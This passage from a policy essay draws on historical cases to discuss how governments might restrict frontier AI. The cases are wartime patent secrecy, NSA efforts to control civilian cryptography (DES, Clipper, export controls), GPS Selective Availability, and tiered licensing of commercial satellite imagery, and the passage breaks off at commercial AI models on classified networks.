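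This supports the idea that a wartime programme can leave behind a strong civilian industry. But Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying the result today, because research is now much larger and more global. The wartime office brought money and researchers to fields that had little of either. A government AI project would probably have to hire many of its researchers from companies already working on the same problems.

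### What patent secrecy cost

The same war provides unusually good evidence on secrecy. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders. They covered about one in 25 applications overall, but in some years they covered more than half of those in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Officials lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

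Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which eventually became patents, and measured how often later patents cited them. Secret patents tended to be more important than open ones, so he compared the gap between the two for early and late applications within the same field and year.

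Gross found no clear effect of secrecy on citations across all patents. Among applicants without wartime research contracts, however, he found that secret patents from 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited at all than similar patents that officials had reviewed and left open. By 1945 the gap had reversed, a swing of about 13 points. The missing citations were mainly from inventions that others would have made three or four years later, and the difference faded after that. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss.

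The effects on companies lasted longer. Among companies with at least one secrecy order in a field, those whose wartime applications there were all secret were about 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the early 1950s than those with almost none secret, after allowing for their pre-war records. The estimate for small applicants was about 65 points. Gross thinks the companies probably cut or redirected their research, though some may have kept inventing and stopped applying for patents. If they had only changed how they protected inventions, he would expect large companies to have reacted more.

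Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of those from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights because the American secrecy order prohibited it from pursuing the application it needed to keep them.

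The orders appear to have kept information out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when officials lifted the orders. This is fairly convincing evidence about publication but not about spying, and Gross excluded the atomic bomb project's patents.

Contractors for the wartime research office fared much better, with no detectable loss of citations. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and they already had the government as a customer. An AI company with both advantages would probably suffer less than one that officials only ordered to keep its work secret.

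Frontier AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so an order covering those methods would take less information away from other researchers than the wartime orders did. The order could still cost a company a lot if it also stopped sales.

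## Cryptography: secret and public research side by side

Officials lifted the wartime secrecy orders within a few years, but secret and public research in cryptography have gone on side by side for half a century. The public research started from almost nothing; Diffie and Landau (2007) write in *Privacy on the Line* that no openly cryptographic work of any significance appeared in print in the United States between 1949 and 1967. Whitfield Diffie helped change this, so he is not a neutral historian.

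### One discovery, made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret number that controls how a cipher scrambles and unscrambles a message. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, thought of a way around this. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces Ellis's idea to a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone, who had proposed that the receiver of a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what he had added and could subtract it, so the caller needed no secret.

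*Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares the idea to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Anyone can lock a message in a box with one of them, but only Bob can open it. Ellis could not find a mathematical version of the padlock. Clifford Cocks found one at GCHQ in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another.

Cocks's method uses prime numbers. Suppose Bob picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send him the number 4, Alice raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. He could find the 7 only because he knew the two primes. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but nobody in the 1970s could do the same for the product of two primes with fifty digits each. The method also works in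 reverse as a signature, because a number that can be decoded with Bob's published key must have come from Bob.

Researchers outside government found all of this within a few years.

| | In secret, at GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of a public key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie, Hellman and Merkle, 1974–75 |
| A method based on prime factors | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (RSA), 1977 |
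| A way to agree on a secret key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

GCHQ was therefore two to five years ahead, but it kept its work secret until December 1997. Diffie accepts that the British discovered public-key cryptography independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ released Ellis's original papers only in 2016, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports.

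The lead seems to have achieved little. Schneier thinks GCHQ had the mathematics but did not grasp its significance. The NSA began using public-key methods only with equipment it developed in the 1980s, and the first of its new secure telephones arrived in late 1987. By then a company founded by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman was selling an email encryption program.

### The Data Encryption Standard

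In the early 1970s, US civilian agencies needed a cipher for sensitive but unclassified data. The NSA did not want to give them one of its own because, as Diffie and Landau explain, it feared a published design would reveal how it built its other ciphers. The National Bureau of Standards asked outsiders for proposals in 1973 and again in 1974, and chose a cipher from IBM, which had developed encryption for Lloyds Bank's cash machines. The NSA advised on the design, and the bureau issued the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

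Critics mainly objected that the key was too short. A DES key has 56 bits (binary digits), so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and an attacker with enough computing power can try them all. Each additional bit doubles the work. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on a declassified NSA history, writes that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. The compromise made a full search 256 times easier than with 64 bits.

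According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), some of the NSA's changes to DES also seem to have strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, an attack not widely known at the time. Outsiders could not tell these changes from sabotage, because the NSA had asked IBM not to discuss what it had learned from the agency's tests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the design.

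DES was a civilian encryption product. Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977, now says the agency wanted a level of encryption that would protect people and companies from everyone except a country determined to break the code.

Such a compromise gets worse with age. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. Most participants at a 1976 workshop had estimated that a machine costing $10–12 million would need between six months and ten years to search all the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a $250,000 machine. The scientists had been about right, but banks still relied on DES, which was by then 21 years old.

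### Warnings and secrecy orders

Officials had some control over DES because the government was choosing a standard, but they had much less over university researchers. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that its publications and meetings on cryptography might violate arms export law. Foreigners could read the papers and attend the talks, so publishing might count as exporting a weapon. Journalists at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The Senate committee later found that he had written the letter on his own initiative.

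The letter still led the RSA team at MIT to stop distributing its paper for a while. At Stanford, Martin Hellman asked the university's lawyer whether he and his students could present their work at a conference that October. The lawyer thought they could, but Hellman recalled him adding that if they lost in court, Stanford could not go to jail for them. Two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks. Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they would not tell him.

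In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they made private researchers get permission before disclosing their ideas. But the opinion was internal and bound nobody, as Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, and the rules stayed in place.

The NSA also used patent secrecy orders. In October 1977 a foundation at the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device by the computer scientist George Davida. About six months later the patent office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. The notice included no justification for the order and no instructions for appealing it, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

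Davida protested publicly, and the patent office lifted the order in June 1978. The official explanation was a "bureaucratic snafu", according to *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau, 1988). Davida's department had already published the invention in a technical report, so the order could not have kept it secret. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer says the foundation never used the formal appeal process, and he credits contacts made by the university's administration with getting the order lifted. An inventor without a university's support might have waited much longer.

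That same year the NSA requested a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle hoped to sell. Inman had decided to "err on the side of national security", according to a passage of the NSA history that a reader posted on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The inventors got a senator's help, and the patent office rescinded the order in October. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived".

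Agencies did not always agree. In January 1987 the Army had the patent office impose a secrecy order on three Israeli scientists, including Adi Shamir of the RSA team, for a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. The government withdrew the order, and Landau thinks the NSA probably helped get it withdrawn.

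### The voluntary review

Inman first wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research directly, similar to the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls on trade and research. In 1979 he publicly warned that open publication was harming national security, and said he would seek legislation if researchers did not reach an agreement with him.

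The American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they had no clearances and could not judge for themselves how much secrecy the NSA needed.

In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought a voluntary system might become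 compulsory, and that the country had more to fear from spies and thieves reading poorly protected business data.

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. The 46 papers were a fairly large share of a field that published fewer than 100 a year, and MIT routinely sent in its cryptography papers. Two years later, however, Pierce wrote that researchers were mostly ignoring the system.

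Accounts of how the review ended also differ. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, with only a few requests for changes over the years. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade because people had found so many uses for cryptography. Both accounts could be true if the NSA never formally closed the review but researchers stopped using it as the field grew much larger.

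The NSA's biggest worry was a "blockbuster" paper that reached a journal before its reviewers could react. (Anthropic and OpenAI handled such a discovery in December 2026 by deciding themselves to withhold their methods.) The NSA had already missed one threat when it reviewed and approved the grant that Ron Rivest later used to develop RSA, because the proposal was too general for anyone to spot the danger. The agency was the country's largest employer of mathematicians and still could not predict which cryptography grant would matter. Reviewers of AI research would face far more papers in a much broader field, so they would probably do no better.

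### Selling secret ciphers to civilians

In the mid-1980s the NSA tried to win civilian customers back from DES. It invited companies with security clearances to build its secret ciphers into their products, on chips coated to make them hard to take apart. It told banks that it would stop supporting DES in 1988. Bankers were furious, because the government had pressed them to invest in DES only a few years earlier, and they could not use a secret American cipher with banks abroad. The standards bureau renewed DES over the NSA's objections, and the new products sold poorly.

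Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put the civilian standards agency in charge of protecting unclassified government data. But the agency had 16 people working on computer security and a budget of $1.1 million, while the NSA's unclassified programme had 300 people and $40 million. Under a 1989 agreement, the two agencies reviewed proposed standards together before the public saw them, and Diffie and Landau think this left the NSA in control.

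Secret ciphers did well with customers who already handled secrets. The NSA's secure telephone, the STU-III, had sold more than 300,000 units by the mid-1990s. Its three manufacturers, AT&T, Motorola and Lockheed Martin, made civilian versions in parallel with the classified one, selling a commercial model that used DES and an export model that used their own ciphers. These models cost more because fewer were made, and people generally presumed that they were less secure than the government model.

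AT&T then designed a much simpler device for the mass market. It fitted into a telephone's cord, cost $1,295, and encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared it would make wiretaps useless. The NSA asked AT&T to use a different chip, called Clipper, and in April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed it as a national standard.

Clipper used a classified cipher called Skipjack, whose 80-bit key made it much stronger than DES. But the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. At the start of a call the chip sent a signal that investigators with legal authority and both halves of the key could use to decrypt the conversation.

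Almost all of the 320 public comments were hostile. Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys, and manufacturers objected to a standard they could not read or build. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994. By the autumn of 1995, AT&T had sold about 17,000 of its telephone devices in all versions. The FBI had bought 9,000 of those, with Clipper inside, to get the market started.

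AI customers already buy access to models they cannot inspect, so secrecy alone might not deter them. But if US officials could monitor an American model, foreign banks would have the same reason to avoid it that they had to avoid Clipper.

### Export controls and the Bernstein case

After Clipper failed, export controls were the main tool the government had left. They covered only foreign sales, but software companies wanted to sell one product worldwide, so the limits also weakened what Americans could buy. Exporters could get quick approval for certain ciphers with 40-bit keys, which are 65,536 times easier to search than DES keys. From 1997 the government also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way to recover the keys.

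These limits were difficult to enforce. In the early 1990s PGP, an email encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for illegal export. MIT Press then printed the program as a 600-page book, in a typeface that computers could scan, and sold it around the world. The Justice Department dropped the case.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish his encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court withdrew that decision to let a larger panel hear the case, but the government changed its regulations before the larger panel could rule. As with *The Progressive*, the government avoided a final ruling. AI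 companies could cite Bernstein's victories if officials tried to stop them publishing code, but the decisions are not binding precedent and would be harder to apply to model weights.

Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the lawsuit. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes Microsoft and other companies demanding to sell their best security products overseas, and argues that the American computer industry had become unrivalled at developing strong encryption. German companies were already selling strong encryption to customers American companies could not serve. In 1996 a National Research Council panel recommended looser controls and wider use of encryption. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, so officials could not easily say the panel didn't know the secrets. Even the NSA supported looser rules by the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts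 to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Programmers could post open-source encryption online if they notified the government. Some controls remain, but most of the restrictions that had worried researchers since 1977 were gone by then.

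### What stayed secret

The government chose a replacement for DES very differently, through an open competition. It announced the competition in January 1997, and cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's entries in public. The winning entry, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. In 2003 the government approved AES for protecting classified information, including Top Secret information if the key was long enough, but the NSA had to approve the products that used it.

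The NSA later went further with its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, which lets agencies send classified data through approved commercial products. The data usually has two independent layers of encryption, so a flaw in one does not expose it. The government therefore became a customer for technology it had once tried to restrict, much as it is now a customer for AI.

The NSA still designs secret ciphers for some of its most sensitive systems. It also keeps secret its code-breaking methods and which commercial products it can defeat. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret NSA effort to weaken commercial encryption.

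Diffie and Landau explain why it makes sense to keep code-breaking more secret than ciphers. A cipher can be useful even when its design is public, just as door locks are useful even though burglars know how they work. But a spy agency that reveals which messages it can read will soon lose the ability to read them. In 1927 the British government admitted in Parliament that it had been reading Soviet messages. The Soviet Union changed its diplomatic codes within weeks, and British intelligence still could not read them in 1946.

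### Was it worth it?

Critics of the NSA argue that secrecy gave governments a few years' advantage and left civilians less secure. GCHQ's short lead supports them, and so does the failure of nearly every attempt to stop researchers from publishing. The weaknesses in civilian systems lasted much longer. A National Research Council panel warned in 1996 that calls between mobile phones and their base stations were not encrypted. Diffie and Landau blame Clipper for ending the first secure telephone aimed at a mass market.

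The NSA's defenders can reply that the controls protected intelligence when few civilians needed encryption. American companies exported only $800,000 worth of cryptographic devices in 1978, according to Pierce. Inman says that foreign governments and others adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less than it expected. He attributes the slow adoption to a lack of demand. Export controls may also have slowed adoption by keeping strong encryption out of ordinary software, where people would have used it without thinking about it.

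Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the messages the NSA read are still mostly secret, while the harm to companies and researchers is public. But restricting products clearly worked better than restricting ideas, although product restrictions became much more expensive as businesses moved online. Inman has changed his mind. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make their ciphers available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm that weak private security can do.

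This conclusion is only partly useful for AI. Strong encryption mostly helps people defend themselves, so once businesses needed it, officials had a security reason to let it spread. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so selling it widely could be as much like publishing the NSA's code-breaking methods as like publishing a better cipher.

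## GPS and satellite images: limits on civilian use that were later relaxed

Civilians eventually got ciphers as strong as many of the government's own. With GPS and satellite images, the US government first let civilians have deliberately weakened versions of military capabilities, then relaxed the limits. Officials who wanted companies to sell a reduced version of a frontier model would be trying something similar.

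### GPS and the deliberate error

The Defense Department developed GPS for military use. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can work out its location. The satellites send an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one for the US military and its allies, whose receivers need a secret key to use it.

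During the 1990s the government also deliberately made the open signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* explains that this practice altered the part of the message that gives the time of transmission. Radio waves travel 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors were enough to make a civilian receiver calculate its position wrongly by a wide margin. Military receivers could remove the error with their key.

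President Clinton ended the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. Officials predicted in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20, but the actual results were better. *Data From the First Week*, on the government's GPS website, compares a day of readings with and without the error at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky. It reports that 95% of readings fell within 45 metres with the error and within 6.3 metres without it. In a football stadium, the new signal could show the yard marker nearest to someone, while the old one could show only whether they were on the field or in the stands.

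By then the error was fairly easy to remove. A ground station that knows its exact location can compare it with the position GPS gives and broadcast the difference. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so they can subtract it. PocketGPSWorld's *GPS Selective Availability lifted 10 years ago* argues that these correction services, known as differential GPS, had made the deliberate error useless. The government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) mentions that the Coast Guard ran one, so the government was funding a service to correct an error it had added itself.

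Clinton's (2000) *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* gave two other reasons. Civilians had come to depend on GPS for navigation, telecommunications, oil exploration and emergency response, and a more accurate signal would make them safer and more productive. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when national security required it, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal for the whole world. The Secretary of Defense recommended the change, and according to threat assessments it would have minimal impact on national security.

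Clinton had promised in 1996 to end Selective Availability by 2006, with yearly reviews starting in 2000. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reports that many observers had expected it to end in 2003 or 2004, and nobody had expected May 2000. Foreign competition may explain the timing. Europe was planning its own navigation satellites, and Inside GNSS reports that the head of NASA flew to a conference in Scotland to announce the news, particularly to Europeans. However, Clinton's statement does not mention the European system.

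In September 2007, the US government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without Selective Availability, the feature that had deliberately made civilian signals less accurate. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the official GPS site, this made permanent the 2000 decision to stop using the feature and removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users. Until then, a company that built a product around accurate GPS had to rely on the government's promise not to reintroduce the error.

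Civilian agencies also have a formal say in how GPS develops. The military operates the satellites, but a committee chaired jointly by the deputy secretaries of Defense and Transportation coordinates policy. Its members include the State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar committee for AI would need a department to represent civilian customers, as Transportation does for pilots and drivers, and it is not obvious which department could.

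### From spy satellites to licensed companies

The government owned GPS and could improve the civilian signal at any time. Satellite imaging is a closer parallel to AI because private companies eventually built the satellites, and officials had to decide what those companies could sell.

At first only governments had imaging satellites, and they let only a few people with security clearances see the pictures, according to the National Security Archive. In 1972 the United States launched the first Landsat, a civilian satellite that took much coarser images. For national security reasons, officials initially tried to limit what Landsat and any commercial satellites could do.

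Congress opened satellite imaging to companies with the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, which lets the Secretary of Commerce license private imaging satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. No private imaging satellites existed when the Act passed, so the law created a new business, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had for nuclear power.

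In March 1994, the presidential directive *Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* set out how officials should use this power. The White House expected the market for space imagery to reach as much as $15 billion by 2000, and hoped that defence companies would find commercial uses for their technology. Officials would generally look favourably on a satellite if its capabilities were already available or planned on the world market. In return, a company had to keep a year's record of what it had told its satellites to photograph and let the government see that record, according to the text published by SpaceNews.

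Licences also let the government order a company to temporarily stop collecting or distributing images of an area, a power called "shutter control". CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) points out that such an order applies to a satellite company rather than a news publisher, which largely protects the order from First Amendment challenges. Companies also accepted the condition before launching anything, so the government avoided the problem it had faced with *The Progressive* and Daniel Bernstein.

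The other main limit was on resolution, measured by the width of ground that each pixel covers. The first high-resolution commercial satellite, Ikonos, launched in 1999 with pixels about a metre wide. By the early 2010s American companies could sell images with 50-centimetre pixels. In June 2014 the government allowed the largest of these companies, DigitalGlobe, to sell images with 25-centimetre pixels, as *Government to allow sale of higher resolution commercial imagery* (2014) reports. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels covering the same area.

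DigitalGlobe already had a satellite that could take 41-centimetre images, but it had been selling customers blurrier ones. It could now sell the sharper images immediately. It had to wait to sell 31-centimetre images from its next satellite until six months after that satellite became operational, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. New regulations removed the general resolution limits in 2020. The WorldView Legion satellites, which the same company (now called Vantor) launched in 2024 and 2025, have a resolution of 34 centimetres, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Cost and engineering probably now limit the resolution of ordinary satellite photographs more than the law does.

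Israel is an exception. American companies may not distribute images of it that are sharper than those the Commerce Department has found to be available from commercial sources.

### The 2020 rule

By 2020 foreign competition had made many of the old limits pointless. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) put the number of foreign imaging systems in 2006 at about 29 and estimated that more than 250 others had begun operating or been planned since. American companies could not sell images sharper than 50 centimetres from radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness, while some foreign competitors were selling them at 24. NOAA observed that even if officials loosened each limit as soon as a foreign company passed it, American companies could at best match their foreign competitors.

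NOAA's 2019 proposal would have sorted satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by a fixed list of technical criteria. Companies complained that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. The final rule is instead based on whether a customer can already get much the same data elsewhere.

| Tier | Who already offers similar data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Basic conditions only, with no shutter control |
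| 2 | Only other US licence holders | Shutter control, and limits on photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | Tier 2 restrictions, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

An American satellite that could reveal military movements may face almost no restrictions if a foreign company sells similar pictures, because restricting the satellite would not stop an enemy from buying those pictures abroad.

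The regulations in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020) set deadlines for each step. The Commerce Department has seven days to check that an application is complete and another seven to choose a tier, after consulting the Defense and State departments. For a Tier 3 system, those two departments have 21 days to say what extra conditions they want. Commerce must decide on the licence within 60 days of telling the applicant the application is complete. If it misses that deadline, the applicant can demand a licence, which Commerce must grant within three days unless it has specific, credible evidence that the company will break the rules.

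Commerce is supposed to make the extra conditions as light as possible. It has to consider, for example, whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether the government could address the risk less restrictively. But it must accept the Defense or State Department's answers as final, so the test gives companies less protection than it appears to.

The time limits are stricter. An extra condition initially lasts at most a year from when the government first gets data good enough to judge what the new system can do. Officials can extend it twice, by a year each time. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or State can ask for more time, and neither can delegate the request. The government is meant to use these years to adapt, for example by learning to hide equipment from a new kind of sensor, before foreign companies catch up. If those companies catch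 up sooner, Commerce can move the system to a lower tier.

The first deadline came in July 2023, and the government mostly kept its promise. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* announced the end of 39 temporary conditions, including all those on the most common type of commercial imaging radar. Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies* included a 16-centimetre radar image of a pineapple garden maze in Hawaii. A few conditions remained at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must justify them again every year.

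Outsiders cannot easily judge the remaining restrictions because officials write the conditions separately for each company. Breaking Defense (2023) also reported that the licensing office did not provide a detailed list of what it had lifted. In March 2025 the House of Representatives passed *H. R. 1325* (2025), a bill that would require a yearly list of licences by tier, with the reason for each choice.

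The Commerce Department proposed another change in April 2026. Its Office of Space Commerce would certify new space missions after a single review covering national security, foreign relations and safety. Companies would still need their existing imaging licences, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, but the licensing office could accept a certificate in place of the separate review for Tier 3 conditions. Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes Space Commerce Certification Process* notes that the requirements for a certificate are still unknown, so it is too early to tell whether the change would ease the restrictions or only move them into the certification process.

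### The government as the main customer

The United States has never formally used shutter control, according to CJR. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could take high-resolution pictures of the country, and the Pentagon bought all its available imaging time instead of invoking shutter control.

Imaging companies have long depended on government purchases. Route Fifty's *White House sets new policy on remote-sensing systems* (2003) reports that a presidential policy that year cited the government's growing need for private satellites and stressed that companies should build them to official security standards. In 2010 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, awarded DigitalGlobe and its rival GeoEye ten-year contracts worth up to $7.3 billion in total. Such long contracts help a company finance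 satellites before it has many private customers, but they also leave it vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2012, cuts took away much of the money GeoEye had been counting on, and DigitalGlobe agreed to merge with it.

The government's influence became much more visible after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a California company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf on 6 March and soon extended the delay to 14 days. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that on 4 April Planet told customers the government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely. Planet complied, withholding images taken since 9 March and releasing others case by case. Vantor said the government had not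 contacted it, but it was already limiting access under its own policy.

CJR describes the request as voluntary. It was not subject to the limits on a formal order, which would have had to cover the smallest area and last for the shortest time necessary, and could not have applied to a Tier 1 satellite. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor wars, says he thinks the companies cooperate because the US government is their biggest customer. This is plausible, although Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies.

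A short delay was reasonable on security grounds, since fresh pictures can help an enemy choose targets, but the case for an indefinite delay was much weaker. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and he suspected that officials also wanted to avoid embarrassment. Early in the war, Planet's images had helped journalists show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people.

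The blackout was also incomplete. Iran had its own satellite images, and the US government imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying it with more. *The Washington Post* checked images released by Iran against older Planet pictures and coarser European ones, and found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites. Its reporters could have been more precise with Planet's recent pictures. No foreign company matched Planet's daily coverage, so the restriction did keep some information from the public, but it probably kept less from Iran. Planet restored its Middle East images in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

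Restrictions like this may also create foreign competition, which would make future restrictions useless. In 2025 the Trump administration temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images the US government had bought. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from foreign governments that wanted their own satellites and data.

### Could officials grade access to AI in the same way?

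A similar system for AI would compare each new model with those already on sale. If a foreign company sold an equivalent, or anyone could download one, the developer would face few restrictions. If only American companies had equivalents, officials could order them all to suspend a service in an emergency. If nobody had one, the developer might have to limit access for up to a year. Banks and hospitals could use that year to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals got the same model, much as the military uses the time to adapt to a new sensor.

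This has an advantage over a fixed threshold, because the restrictions would loosen as soon as they stopped working. Officials base the classified hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409 on what a model can do, which makes it more like the criteria that NOAA abandoned in 2020.

The hard part would be deciding which models are equivalent. An engineer can calculate a camera's resolution before launch, and a resolution limit is a single number. Under the 2020 rule, officials judge whether one source of data could replace another in the market by comparing their resolution, the wavelengths they record, how often they photograph a place, and at what time of day. An AI agency could weigh several abilities in the same way if it knew what they were.

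But an agency often would not know everything an AI model can do, because users find abilities that the developers missed. A camera with 34-centimetre pixels, by contrast, will never take 10-centimetre pictures, whatever a customer asks for. Two AI models could get the same scores on every official test and still differ in the one ability that matters. An agency might then put a uniquely dangerous model in the lowest tier because a foreign model had matched its scores.

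Foreign availability is also a weaker reason to lift restrictions when the government cannot adapt. An army that knows a satellite is overhead can move its equipment under cover. But if a foreign company releases a model with a dangerous ability nobody can defend against, letting American companies sell the same thing could still make matters worse, because more people would have it and it might be cheaper or easier to use. NOAA argued that a restriction achieves nothing once foreigners sell the same product. This argument is strongest when the buyer is a determined state, which will go to the trouble of buying abroad, and weaker when the buyer is a careless criminal, who may not.

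Shutter control would work for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can suspend a customer or the whole service, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Officials would also have trouble choosing what to block. Planet could withhold pictures of Iran and keep selling pictures of Brazil, but limiting an AI model by location would be less effective, because a hacker in Brazil can attack a bank in any country. An AI company would have to restrict particular customers or kinds of requests, and customers might get around those limits by combining a weakened model with other tools, as GPS users did when they combined the degraded signal with correction signals.

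The time limits would also need to be much shorter, since even a one-year restriction could cover most of the period when a company can charge a premium for its best model.

Finally, officials could rely less on purchases to influence AI companies than they could with satellite companies. Frontier AI companies earn most of their money from businesses and consumers, so they would lose less revenue by refusing a government request than a satellite company whose largest customer is the government. The government would therefore more often need legal power to give orders. Congress gave it that power over private imaging satellites before any existed.

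## Commercial AI models on classified networks

US agencies put copies of commercial models on isolated government networks for classified work. This spares them the cost of developing the technology but leaves them dependent on companies that can refuse their terms.

### How a commercial model gets onto a secret network

Anthropic's Claude was among the first commercial AI models used on classified networks. US intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic relied on other companies for the secure systems. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal under which Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon Web Services provided the software platform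 and cloud computers.

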